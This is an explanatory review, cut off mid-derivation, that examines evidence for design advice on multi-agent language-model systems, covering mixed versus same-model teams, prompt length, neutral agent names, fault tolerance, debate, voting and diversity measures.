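# Designing Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems: Evidence on Mixed Models, Short Prompts, Neutral Names and Fault Tolerance

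## Multi-agent systems and four pieces of design advice

A multi-agent system is software in which two or more AI agents work on one task, either by messaging each other or by producing separate outputs that a later step combines. The agents discussed here all run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such systems are most developed in programming. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe commercial coding agents that start extra "worker" agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Outside programming, they had not yet seen a company deliberately link different agents across several of its business functions.

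Anyone who builds a multi-agent system faces questions that don't arise with a single chatbot, such as whether all the agents should run on the same model and what should happen when one stops responding. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) offers four short guidelines that answer some of these questions, drawn from a study of group chats among language models. Understanding the guidelines requires a few terms, starting with "agent".

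### What an agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot open a file or run a program. Developers turn it into an agent by placing it in a loop. The model generates a plan for making progress on the task, the surrounding software carries out an action, such as running code or searching the web, and the result goes back to the model as new input. Before the loop starts, the agent receives a system prompt, which contains instructions that apply throughout.

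Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three short equations. At step t the agent has a history hₜ, which begins with the task and grows as the work goes on:

aₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(aₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

The language model supplies π, which uses the history to pick the next action a. The environment E returns an observation o, and f appends both to the history, dropping material when the history is too long for the model to process at once.

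Suppose a shop wants a small program that takes an order date and a number of working days, skips weekends and public holidays, and returns the day the parcel arrives. A single agent could write the code, run it on a few dates, read the error messages, fix the code and reread the result. Kim and colleagues would call this a single-agent system, even with the rereading, because one model works through one sequence of steps.

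A system becomes multi-agent when the work runs in separate loops with separate histories. One agent writes the program, another tests it, and a third reviews the code and the test results before anything goes to the shop. All three may be copies of one model (a same-model team) or run on different models (a mixed team). Copies still count as separate agents because each has its own instructions and history. The tester has no access to the writer's reasoning unless the system passes it on.

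That separation means that a tester with a fresh history may not inherit the writer's misreading of the task, and that several agents can work at the same time. But anything the tester needs from the writer's history has to fit into a message, and messages lose detail. If the shop closes on 24 December and the writer's handover note omits this, the tester will check the program against the wrong calendar. Kim and colleagues call this drawback a "coordination tax".

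Reid and colleagues use the term multi-agent system only for agents that can affect what the others do or know, while Kim and colleagues also include agents that work in isolation and have their outputs combined at the end. The wider definition is more useful here because having isolated agents vote is a serious alternative to having them communicate.

### The choices a designer makes

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the agents themselves from the rules that connect them, and list what those rules have to fix. Add the choice of models and instructions, and the designer of the delivery-date team faces roughly these questions:

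- Which model does each agent run on? The reviewer could be a third copy of the writer's model or come from a different developer.
- What does the system prompt contain? It may hold only a name, or a page of duties and coding conventions, or a persona, meaning a character or style of reasoning for the agent to adopt.
- What does each agent receive about the others? The tester might get the finished file alone, or the writer's whole transcript, and it may or may not learn which model the writer runs on.
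- Who can send messages to whom, and do the agents act in turn or all at once?
- Who has the last word, and how do several outputs become one?
- When does the work stop? Common rules are a fixed number of rounds, agreement among the agents, or an exhausted budget.
- What happens when an agent fails? The system can retry, fall back on a default, carry on without that agent, or abort.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov remark that builders usually leave the answer about failure implicit. This matters because agents can fail in more than one way. A tester that crashes produces an error message or noticeably stops responding. But if a test report looks normal and omits the one test that went wrong, the reviewer has no sign of trouble. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, call a failure silent when the work continues with no immediate warning and the task then fails.

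### Who talks to whom

A system's topology is the pattern of permitted messages. In a sequential topology, each agent passes its work to the next. For example, the writer passes code to the tester, and the tester passes the code and results to the reviewer. This is easy to follow and requires few messages, but early mistakes are passed along with the work, and the reviewer receives only what the tester sends.

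In a hierarchical topology, one agent supervises the others. The supervisor, which many developers call an orchestrator, splits up the task, assigns the parts to the writer and the tester, collects their results and decides whether they are good enough. The workers don't need to communicate with each other. The system depends on the supervisor, which can catch a worker's error but can also impose its own errors on all the workers.

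In a flat topology, no agent outranks another and each can message all the others, as in a group chat. The number of one-way channels, n(n − 1) for n agents, grows quickly, from six with three agents to 42 with seven. Kim and colleagues call this arrangement decentralized and the supervised one centralized. They also describe an independent design, in which agents send their work only to a final combining step, and a hybrid, in which a supervisor is in charge but some workers can also message each other.

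These names are not standard, and "flat" needs particular care. Zhou and colleagues use it for a line of agents with one extra branch, not for a group chat. In the delivery-date team, the writer would send its evidence to the tester as usual and also send a copy straight to the reviewer. A finding about one kind of flat system may not apply to the other.

### Turning several outputs into one

Suppose the designer now has three agents each write the delivery-date program, but the shop needs only one. Reducing the three programs to one is called aggregation. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) compares the main ways of doing it: voting, having a judge choose, and synthesis, which blends the agents' answers.

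A majority vote takes the answer that most agents gave. It needs answers that a computer can match, such as a date or a multiple-choice letter. Two correct programs may have no lines in common, so voting on the code would be useless, but the designer could run all the programs on the same orders and vote on the dates they return. For numerical estimates, the designer can use an average or a median instead.

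A judge, which can be another model, a person or a set of tests, compares the candidates and picks one to use unchanged. This works for essays and programs as well as for dates, and it can select a good answer that only one agent produced, provided the judge recognises it. Blending gives all the candidates to a model that writes a new version from them. A blended program might combine one agent's holiday table with another's neater loop, or it might combine two incompatible definitions of a working day.

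### Self-consistency and debate

Two procedures come up again and again in research on language-model teams. Self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced, uses one model and no conversation. A model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so the same question can produce different lines of reasoning. The procedure exploits this:

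1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Sample many responses to the same question, each independent of the others. Wang and colleagues used 40.
3. Discard the reasoning and return the most frequent final answer.

Given final answers a₁ to aₘ, the procedure returns the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For example, an order is placed on Thursday 24 December 2026 for delivery in three working days, and Christmas Day is the only holiday. The right answer is Wednesday 30 December. If five of nine samples give the 30th, three give the 29th because they count Christmas Day as a working day, and one contains a counting error, the vote returns the 30th.

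The idea is that correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do. When most of the samples leave out the holiday, the vote returns the wrong date, and the agreement makes that date look well supported. Wang and colleagues point out that the method also requires either a fixed set of possible answers or a way to measure whether two free-form answers agree.

Multi-agent debate adds an exchange of answers between agents. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of one model first answer the question separately. The software then pastes the other agents' answers and reasoning into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response. This can go on for several rounds, though Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu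 and Zheng, 2026) follows the same protocol and ends with a majority vote for questions with a definite answer. The hope is that an agent that left out Christmas Day will correct itself once another agent's reasoning mentions it, but an agent with the right date can also abandon it after reading two wrong ones.

These debaters are agents in a limited sense, because they typically have no tools and their loop consists of reading and revising. A debate can also mix models, with each participant running on a different one.

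### Why the budgets have to match

Suppose three agents debate for three rounds and answer more questions correctly than one model that answers once. This result doesn't show whether the conversation helped, because the team generated nine answers and the single model generated one. Extra answers can help without any conversation, which is the basis of self-consistency.

A matched budget removes the difference by letting both sides generate the same amount of model output. Ferreira and colleagues compare teams of three, five and seven agents over three rounds with 9, 15 and 21 independent samples, respectively, combined by a vote. For a mixed team, they draw the independent samples from the same models in the same proportions. Otherwise the team could win just by containing a stronger model than the one used for the samples.

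A debate can cost more than independent sampling even when both generate the same amount of text, because debaters also have to read the transcript. Suppose a question takes 100 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), every answer takes 500, and each debater keeps the full transcript. Nine independent samples read 900 tokens in all. Three debaters read 300 in the first round, 4,800 in the second and 9,300 in the third, for a total of 14,400. Both methods generate 4,500 tokens, but including what they read, the debate processes 18,900 and the independent samples 5,400. A comparison that matches only generated tokens can therefore understate the relative cost of the debate.

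For agents with tools, researchers may match the number of steps instead. Kim and colleagues gave each team member fewer turns of the loop and the single agent proportionally more.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object to fixing the total number of tokens. They argue that a line of agents passing context from stage to stage uses more tokens by design than a set of isolated agents, so equalising the two would mean cutting one short or padding the other. They cap the length of each response instead, leave the total uncapped, and report cost alongside quality. They also require the same model, tools and questions for every design, because a team that can look up more facts may do better for that reason alone. Their approach suits a buyer who wants to know what each design delivers for its price. But testing whether the exchange between agents adds anything beyond more computing requires each design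 to use the same total number of tokens.

### The four guidelines

El Kandoussi addresses his advice to practitioners who deploy several language models together. Put in the terms above, it runs:

1. Build the team from different underlying models, not from copies of one.
2. Keep the identity prompt minimal: tell each agent its own name and who else is present.
3. Refer to the agents by neutral labels such as Agent-A, and keep the real names of their models out of the conversation.
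4. Expect the other agents to redistribute the work when one fails, which offers "a degree of built-in fault tolerance".

The advice on models was originally worded "Maximize architectural diversity", where "architectural" refers to the architecture of the models, not the topology of the system. The advice on prompts uses the phrase "minimal identity scaffolding", in which "scaffolding" is harder to interpret.

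Engineers use "scaffolding" both for the text a model receives and for the program code around it. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), counts the system prompt and tool descriptions as scaffolding and calls the code that runs the loop the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, uses the terms in nearly the opposite way, with "scaffold" meaning the structural code, including the loop. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) use "harness" for everything around the model. They drop the distinction because systems keep reassembling the prompt and the tool list as they run.

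El Kandoussi is referring to prompt text. From here on, this report uses "prompt scaffolding" to mean whatever the system prompt contains about an agent's identity, peers, role and task. His two-line prompt gives the agent a name in a group chat and lists the other participants. Advice to keep this text short does not apply to test runs, permission checks or automatic retries, which are implemented in code.

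Under the guidelines, the delivery-date team would consist of three different models named Agent-A, Agent-B and Agent-C, with no instructions about who writes and who tests. The guidelines don't specify the topology, the aggregation method or the stopping rule. Unlike the other advice, the advice about failure is a forecast of what agents will do. A designer acts on it mainly by leaving out safeguards, such as the spare tester or the check that every test report has arrived.

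## The group-chat experiment behind the advice

El Kandoussi wanted to know whether language models in a shared chat settle into different social roles when nobody assigns them any. He built a browser tool called the War Room, which passes messages between models, and ran 208 conversations with it for about $300. All four guidelines come from those conversations.

### Seven working models and one withdrawn model

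Most of the chats began with a brief for a fictional food-delivery app, with a budget of €50,000 and a deadline three months away. Over 11 rounds, the agents chose technologies, gave each other jobs and agreed on meeting times, but they didn't have to build the app or hand in a plan.

Each agent received the two-line prompt with its own name and the list of participants. In the baseline these names were neutral labels such as Agent-A. The prompt contained nothing about roles, working methods or the form of the answer.

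The experiment used seven working models: three from Meta (LLaMA 3.3 70B, LLaMA 4 Maverick and LLaMA 4 Scout), two from OpenAI (GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-OSS 20B), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. El Kandoussi's paper describes them as seven "model families", but they came from only four developers. All seven have downloadable weights and date from December 2024 to September 2025, so they are well behind the models that companies now use for agents. They all ran on the servers of one hosting company, Groq, which kept response times and error handling the same across models.

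The eighth participant was a version of DeepSeek R1 that no longer worked. El Kandoussi chose it on purpose to see how the other models would respond. Every call to it returned an error notice, which the War Room posted to the whole group. Groq's *Model Deprecation* page lists its shutdown date as 2 October 2025 and LLaMA 4 Maverick's as 9 March 2026, so the mixed chats must have taken place between those dates.

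### Six flags for each message

To compare the agents, he needed to turn 13,786 messages into numbers. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read every message and decided which of six flags applied:

- PHATIC: the message has fewer than 15 words and no real content, such as "Got it."
- META: it comments on how the conversation is going.
- LEAD: it assigns a task to another agent by name.
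- ARCH: it names at least two specific technologies or tools.
- AGREE: it names an agent and expresses agreement.
- COMP, for compensation: it responds to the failed agent in particular.

A message could have several flags or none, and a flag counted only if both judges applied it. El Kandoussi developed the definitions on about 35 pilot runs, then froze them and left the pilot data out of his results. This reduces the risk that he fitted the categories to the findings.

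The judges agreed fairly well. Raw agreement is a poor measure because most flags are absent from most messages. Two judges who each flagged a random 10% of messages would agree on 82% of all messages, mainly because neither had flagged them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It equals (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two judges each flagged 10% of messages and agreed on 95% of all messages, kappa would be 0.13/0.18, or about 0.72.

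The judges' kappa averaged 0.78, ranging from 0.70 for AGREE to 0.94 for PHATIC. El Kandoussi calls the average "substantial" and cites the statistician Mary McHugh on the use of kappa. On McHugh's own scale, values from 0.60 to 0.79 are "moderate". The medical paper *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* prints her scale beside a more lenient one.

One person also coded a random sample of 609 messages. Agreement with Gemini averaged 0.73 and was lowest for META, at 0.56. This level of error is tolerable when comparing whole groups of chats. The check also revealed a serious mistake. The judges had been counting roll calls, in which an agent tagged everybody in the chat, as responses to the failed agent. El Kandoussi wrote a filter to remove the roll calls.

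### Measuring how alike the agents are

Each agent gets a profile of five numbers, which are the shares of its messages that carry PHATIC, META, LEAD, ARCH and AGREE. COMP stays out because it is a reaction to an outside event. The similarity of two profiles x and y is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σᵢ xᵢ² · √Σᵢ yᵢ²)

The result is 1 when two agents use the flags in the same proportions and 0 when they have no flag in common.

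In an invented example, half of Agent-A's messages are short filler, and its profile is (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1). Agent-B mostly talks about technology, and its profile is (0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2). Multiplying the profiles position by position and adding the results gives 0.23. Dividing that by the product of the profiles' lengths, which are about 0.57 and 0.71, gives a similarity of about 0.57, almost exactly the average in the mixed groups.

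A low average similarity, which El Kandoussi calls behavioural differentiation and treats as something a designer should want, may not make a team more useful. In the invented pair, Agent-A differs from Agent-B largely because it posts so much filler. If it discussed technology instead, the team would become less differentiated and probably more useful.

The measure also doesn't reflect whether a message is correct. In the delivery-date team, the writer and the tester could have completely different profiles and both fail to account for Christmas Day. Because the measure compares only proportions, two agents have a similarity of 1 when one sends every kind of flagged message half as often as the other.

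### The twelve series

Each series changed one feature of the baseline, at least in intention.

| Series | Change from the baseline | Runs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None: seven different models, neutral labels | 21 | 0.56 |
| B | Eight copies of LLaMA 3.3 70B | 21 | 0.85 |
| C | Real model names | 21 | 0.77 |
| K1 | No list of peers in the prompt | 15 | 0.56 |
| K2 | No name for the agent itself | 15 | 0.68 |
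| K3 | Empty system prompt | 15 | 0.89 |
| F | One agent alone | 21 | No group to compare |
| E | Speaking order shuffled | 21 | Not given |
| G | Brief in English | 21 | Not given |
| H | Brief for an open-air festival | 15 | Not given |
| I | Higher temperature (0.95, up from 0.8) | 11 | Not given |
| J | 20 rounds | 11 | Not given |

Series E, G, H, I and J were meant to test whether the pattern holds when the order, language, task, temperature or length changes. Without similarity scores for these series, readers can't tell whether it does. The festival series matters most because ARCH counts technologies, which are more likely to come up in discussions of an app project than of a festival.

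### Different models against copies of one

The gap between the mixed groups (0.56) and the copies (0.85) is the study's best-supported result. Their confidence intervals, 0.48 to 0.65 and 0.80 to 0.89, are far apart. In the baseline, all five flags varied between agents by more than chance would explain, especially PHATIC and AGREE. Kimi K2 often failed to respond and sent only about half its expected messages, so El Kandoussi repeated the analysis without it and got 0.55 for the mixed groups and 0.85 for the copies. The difference also remained when he counted flags that only one judge had applied.

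It is less clear how much of the gap comes from mixing models. LLaMA 3.3 70B was the only model he tried as a same-model team, and he picked it because it was neither the largest nor the smallest in the pool. Eight copies of Kimi K2 might have varied more, or less. The same-model groups also had eight working agents and no error notices, while the mixed groups had seven and kept receiving notices about the failed one. Some of the extra variety could come from models reacting differently to those notices. A series with seven copies of LLaMA and the same failed DeepSeek agent would have settled this.

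El Kandoussi argues that the variety comes from interaction rather than from the individual models. He bases this on series F, in which each agent ran alone. Only 4.2% of the messages in that series had any of the five flags, compared with 64.3% in the baseline groups, and four of the flags never appeared.

Two of those four were almost certain to fall when an agent worked alone, because LEAD requires the agent to give a task to another named agent and AGREE requires it to name an agent it agrees with. META was also likely to fall, since it needs a conversation to comment on and an agent has little reason to write "Got it." when nobody has said anything. Only ARCH makes the control somewhat informative, because a model can list technologies by itself, yet the share of messages that did so fell from 39% to 4%.

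So being in a group does change what these models write, but that doesn't show that the group creates the differences between them. Each model could have its own tendencies that appear only in group conversation. The same-model series supports this explanation, since eight copies of LLaMA were in an equally large group and stayed very similar.

The study supports a narrow version of the first guideline, that these seven models produce less similar messages than eight copies of LLaMA 3.3 70B do. Nobody scored the app plans, so the study doesn't show whether the seven models' plans were better.

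### What the two-line prompt does

The prompt experiments only partly support the second guideline, which recommends telling each agent its own name and who else is present. Removing the list of peers (K1) left similarity at 0.56. Removing the agent's own name (K2) raised it to 0.68, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.395), and with 15 runs the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only the empty prompt (K3) clearly raised similarity, to 0.89. Either line may therefore be enough on its own, and there is no evidence that the peer list adds anything to a prompt that already contains the agent's name.

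The empty-prompt result may partly reflect missing names, though El Kandoussi reads it as a loss of social context. Two of the five flags depend on names here too, and K3 is the only group condition whose prompt supplies none. The K1 prompt still gives each agent its own name, which it can use in front of the others, and the K2 prompt still lists the other agents' names.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. One agent assigns tasks in 60% of its messages and agrees with somebody in 10%. Another does the reverse, and both name technologies in 40%. Their profiles are (0, 0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1) and (0, 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6), with a similarity of 0.53. If neither agent knows a name to use, "Someone should set up the payments" no longer counts as LEAD, nor "good idea" as AGREE. Only ARCH is left, so the similarity rises to 1, even though one agent is still mostly assigning tasks and the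 other is still mostly agreeing.

Whether this happened in K3 depends on how often the agents found names to use anyway, and the paper does not break that series down by flag. A drop in LEAD and AGREE would mean that at least part of the 0.89 results from the coding rules.

The experiment doesn't support the word "minimal" in the guideline. El Kandoussi compared two lines with one line and with none. He never tried a longer prompt, so he couldn't tell whether a page of duties would make agents more alike or less, and his claim that two lines unlock the "full differentiation potential" of a group is unsupported. Evidence from *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* points the other way. Groups of agents played a guessing game without talking to one another, and giving each agent a persona produced stable differences that the control groups lacked.

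### Real names and neutral labels

When agents went by their real model names, similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.77 (p = 0.001). All the agents named technologies more often and assigned tasks and expressed agreement less often, and no single model led the chat.

El Kandoussi describes this as a loss of the diversity that a mixed team is meant to provide. For a client who wants an app, though, more talk about databases and payment systems and fewer expressions of agreement could be an improvement. It could also mean that seven agents each list tools while nobody divides up the work. The flags don't show which is the case. Measuring how names affect the outcome requires experiments that score results, such as the cooperative games discussed later.

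It is also unclear which part of a name has the effect. From "GPT-OSS 120B", the other agents can learn the model's brand, its family and that it is six times the size of GPT-OSS 20B. El Kandoussi acknowledges that his design can't separate these. The neutral condition also wasn't fully neutral, because Groq's notices include the name of the withdrawn model. Every mixed group with Agent labels could therefore read that one of its members was a DeepSeek model, and one of the sample messages repeats the full technical name.

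### How the groups responded to the failed agent

The fourth guideline, that other agents will redistribute the work when one fails, is based on messages flagged COMP, which El Kandoussi calls compensation events. He sorts them into three levels. At level 1, an agent remarks that the failed agent is missing. At level 2, it takes on some of that agent's work, and at level 3, it shares the work out among the others.

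The baseline produced 13 events in 21 runs, with eight at level 1, two at level 2 and three at level 3. All 13 came from six runs. In the other fifteen, the coding detected no response to the failure, though everyone could read the notice. The baseline groups sent about 1,500 messages in all, so fewer than one in a hundred concerned the missing member. A designer relying on redistribution would have got it in at most three of the 21 runs.

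Even those three are weak evidence of fault tolerance. DeepSeek was down from the start, so it held no information that the group could lose and left no half-finished work. The others only had to stop assigning it tasks. Announcing a new division of labour in a chat about an imaginary app also doesn't prove that they would have done the work.

The failure was also unusually easy to spot. Nickers's support thread *GROQ ISSUE* preserves the notice for another retired model, which includes the model's name, a statement that it "has been decommissioned" and a link to a page of replacements. A silent failure, such as a believable but wrong budget, produces no such notice.

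Some of the messages that count as compensation are replies to the decommissioning notice. In one of El Kandoussi's examples, LLaMA 4 Scout thanks a colleague for the warning and promises to look at the recommended alternatives. In another, LLaMA 4 Maverick offers to help find substitutes for both DeepSeek and Kimi K2. These are sensible responses to an IT problem, but they don't take over the missing agent's share of the project.

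The 12 series had 166 events, spread unevenly. The baseline rate was about 0.6 per run, compared with 2.4 with real model names and 3.5 with a shuffled speaking order. (The paper calls 2.4 the highest rate but reports the 3.5 in the next sentence.) The real-name and shuffled-order series account for roughly three quarters of all the events. The six remaining series that had any events averaged about one every three runs.

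This puts the third and fourth guidelines in conflict. Neutral labels are supposed to preserve variety, and the group is supposed to cover for a failed member, but in the study, the groups with real names responded to the failure about four times as often as the groups with neutral labels.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. El Kandoussi suggests that the rate is higher because agents refer to "DeepSeek R1" by name, and a response that uses a distinctive name is also easier for a judge or a filter to recognise. He reports no statistical test of the difference. The effect of speaking order is harder to discount, and he doesn't attempt to discount it. If changing the speaking order can multiply the response nearly sixfold, the baseline rate is of little use for predicting what another team would do.

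Series B had no events because it had no failed agent, so the study doesn't show whether mixed teams cope with failure better than copies do. Series F had no events because it had no group. El Kandoussi attributes the lack of events with the empty prompt to the agents not knowing about their peers. But agents without a peer list (K1) did produce events, so they must have learned about one another from the chat.

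### Different talk and better work

El Kandoussi acknowledges that he studied behaviour, not task performance. But the guidelines read as advice for improving a team's results, which assumes that changing how agents talk will also change what they produce. Other researchers have tested that assumption.

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, deliberately changed how agents talked by telling every agent in a team to be unkind, uncooperative, distrustful and so on. A language model then judged how many project milestones each team reached. In GPT-4o's coding teams, the instructions raised the share of questions, disagreements and suggestions, as opposed to acknowledgements, from 44% to 93%.

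The effect on results depended on the task. In coding, only Grok-3 showed a clear drop in milestones, from 14.4 to 10.9, while the other three models showed no significant change. When teams developed research ideas, GPT-4o fell from 10.5 milestones to 3.5, Grok-3 lost about a third of its milestones, and DeepSeek V3.1 lost about 40%. Claude Sonnet 4 was unaffected in both kinds of task. Keluskar and colleagues think bad conversation does less harm in coding because a program has to follow the rules of its language even when the agents writing it are rude to each other. They tested only five coding tasks, so they could have missed a moderate loss.

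Hostile wording caused part of the drop in scores. With a milder instruction to be direct and sceptical of consensus, GPT-4o's research score recovered to 8.9, but the scores for Grok-3 and DeepSeek stayed low.

Within each of these teams, every agent had the same personality. A small follow-up by Keluskar and colleagues comes closer to El Kandoussi's question, because it put a single disagreeable agent into an otherwise ordinary team and varied its place in the order. In all 18 combinations of model, task and position, the team with the disagreeable agent reached fewer milestones than the team without it. The loss was sometimes trivial (10.9 against 11.05 for GPT-4o in coding) and sometimes about half (7.1 against 14.15 for Grok-3). The paper concludes that a disagreeable agent can match or slightly beat the baseline when it goes first, but these results don't support the claim that it can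 beat it. One disagreeable agent is a crude form of variety, and other forms may well help, but making agents different is evidently not a benefit in itself.

The nearest relative of the War Room with answers that can be marked comes from Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. They put four different models into open discussion for four rounds, with no roles, and took a majority vote at the end. On 100 questions from each of five test sets, they compared the team with its best single member:

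| Test set | Team | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic knowledge) | 86.0% | 86.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28.0% | 29.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 63.0% | 73.5% |

Four of these differences amount to a question or two and could be chance, but the mathematics loss is real. The paper's headline figure, a shortfall of up to 41.1%, uses a much harder standard: the score a team would get if it adopted a correct answer whenever any member had one. Mixed teams mostly matched their best member, which a buyer could use alone, but they used several times as much computing. Pappu and colleagues deliberately chose teams of uneven ability, which makes the best member hard to beat.

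On every test set, at least one team member was right on more questions than the best single model answered correctly, so the variety in these teams was potentially useful. The teams' discussions did not take advantage of it. When the researchers told a team which member was strongest on each question, the team beat the best single model on four of the five sets, but nobody has that information in ordinary use.

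Transcripts from a separate set of ranking exercises suggest why. One agent had expert information, and the others knew which agent it was. On two of the three exercises, teams did better the more the others deferred to the expert, and worse the more they proposed a compromise. El Kandoussi codes "I agree with Agent-A" as AGREE whether Agent-A is the expert or the weakest member of the team, so his flags don't show whether the agreement was warranted.

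### Repeating the study

El Kandoussi warns that his results are specific to the model versions he tested and may not apply to other models or tasks. He leaves the quality of the agents' plans to future work. Within those limits, he shows that a group of different models can sound very different from a group of copies of one model, and that small changes to names and prompts can shift how the agents talk.

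No one appears to have repeated the experiment or published a reply. Sciety, a website that collects public reviews of preprints, shows no discussion of El Kandoussi's paper. Most people can no longer rerun the experiment exactly on the same platform, because by 16 August 2026 Groq had withdrawn five of the seven working models from its free and developer tiers. The weights remain available for use elsewhere. Some of the open questions don't need a rerun. El Kandoussi has published all 208 transcripts with their codes, so someone could count how often LEAD and AGREE occur under the empty prompt, or score the plans the agents came up with.

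## Two different models against sixteen copies

The best argument for mixing models is that different models may make different mistakes. Suppose three agents each get one delivery date in five wrong, and the shop uses the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, two or more agents are wrong on 10.4% of orders (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If all three are wrong on the same orders, the majority is wrong on 20%, no better than one agent. Copies of one model are probably nearer the second case, because if one copy tends to overlook Christmas Day, the others will tend to as well.

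*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two different agents can match or beat sixteen identical ones. The experiments did show this, but their conditions matter to anyone who wants to act on the result.

### The sixteen-copy result

The teams ran on three small open models from 2023 and 2024: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They answered questions from seven benchmarks, covering school arithmetic, science, formal logic, medicine, common sense and popular misconceptions. Teams of 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 agents either voted once or debated for four rounds. Some teams also gave each agent its own persona, such as "expert mathematician" or "careful logician". The voting results were:

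| Team | Agents needed to match 16 plain copies | Accuracy at that size | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, no personas | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Copies with personas | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Different models, no personas | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Different models with personas | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

Debate produced much the same pattern. (Another of the paper's tables gives 72.5% for what appears to be the same two-agent voting setup, so the exact averages are uncertain.)

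The two-agent result therefore depends on using both different models and different personas. A team that follows El Kandoussi's advice, with different models and a minimal prompt, is closer to the third row. The setup in that row needed four agents, still far fewer than sixteen, and its best score was six points above the best score for copies.

Sixteen copies are also a weak baseline. Plain copies never averaged more than 65.5% at any team size, and Yang and colleagues report that their scores level off at about four agents. The sixteen-copy score is an average over three same-model teams, one for each model, so a mixed team could beat it and still score below copies of the best model. A designer with access to all three models could use those copies instead.

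Another problem with two-agent votes is that they tie whenever the agents disagree. If the software breaks ties at random, the team is right whenever both agents are right and half the time when only one is, so its accuracy equals the average of their individual accuracies, however much their mistakes overlap. Any gain must then come from personas that make the agents individually better, or from a pair that is stronger than the three-model average. A vote can cancel mistakes only with three or more agents, so the four-agent result is better evidence for mixing.

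For formal logic, the paper gives separate scores for each model, which allows a fairer comparison. Here every team votes and every agent has a persona:

| Agents | Mixed team | Best same-model team |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.4% | 45.2% |
| 4 | 52.4% | 54.0% |
| 8 | 55.6% | 52.4% |
| 12 | 57.9% | 54.0% |
| 16 | 54.0% | 54.8% |

The mixed team wins three times and loses twice. The scores move in steps of about 0.8 points, which implies a test of 126 questions, so the biggest lead is five questions. Yang and colleagues report a much bigger lead, 14.3 points with eight agents, but that is between debating teams. Debate badly hurt the Qwen and Llama teams, though the Mistral teams, which scored lower by voting, did slightly better after it. Eight Llama agents with personas scored 52.4% by voting and 35.7% after debating. The mixed team scored 53.2% after debating, barely more than those Llama agents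 scored by voting, so its big lead in debate comes mostly from the Qwen and Llama teams' losses.

Yang and colleagues also tested two closed models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, but varied only the personas, so these tests don't show whether mixing helps stronger models. The plain GPT-5-mini teams scored between 0% and 6% on four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%. These scores look more like a failure to produce readable answers than bad reasoning. The paper leaves open whether its findings extend to larger models or to agents that use tools.

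### A measure of independent information

Yang and colleagues explain their results with "effective channels", meaning sources of information that don't repeat each other. A copy that repeats an earlier line of reasoning doesn't add a channel. In their model, each new channel has a probability α of revealing any piece of evidence that the team still lacks. After K channels, the expected uncertainty about the answer is at most (1 − α)ᴷ of its starting value. With α = 0.3, the limit is 70% after one channel, 49% after two and 34% after three.

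K can't be observed directly, so they estimate it from the agents' texts. An embedding model turns each of the n outputs into a vector, and the cosine similarities between the vectors fill an n × n matrix. Dividing the matrix by n gives eigenvalues λⱼ that sum to 1, and the estimate is

K* = 2^(−Σⱼ λⱼ log₂ λⱼ)

K* is 1 when all the texts point in the same direction and n when they have nothing in common. For two texts with a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and K* is about 1.22.

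K* requires no answer key, which would make it useful in deployment, but it has the same weakness as El Kandoussi's similarity score, because more varied texts can raise it with little gain in accuracy. On ARC, a set of school science questions, personas raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35 in voting teams but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Different models without personas raised K* less, to 1.25, but raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

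Yang and colleagues found that diversity among the correct responses predicts accuracy better than overall diversity does. This correlation is partly automatic, because when more agents answer correctly, there is more room for variety among the correct responses. Measuring this diversity also requires knowing which answers are correct.

### What thirty agents are worth

A simpler way to count independent agents comes from survey statistics. Let Xᵢ be 1 if agent i is right and 0 if it is wrong. Assume that each of N agents is right with probability p and that any two have correlation r. Each agent contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of r·p(1 − p). The variance of the team's average is therefore

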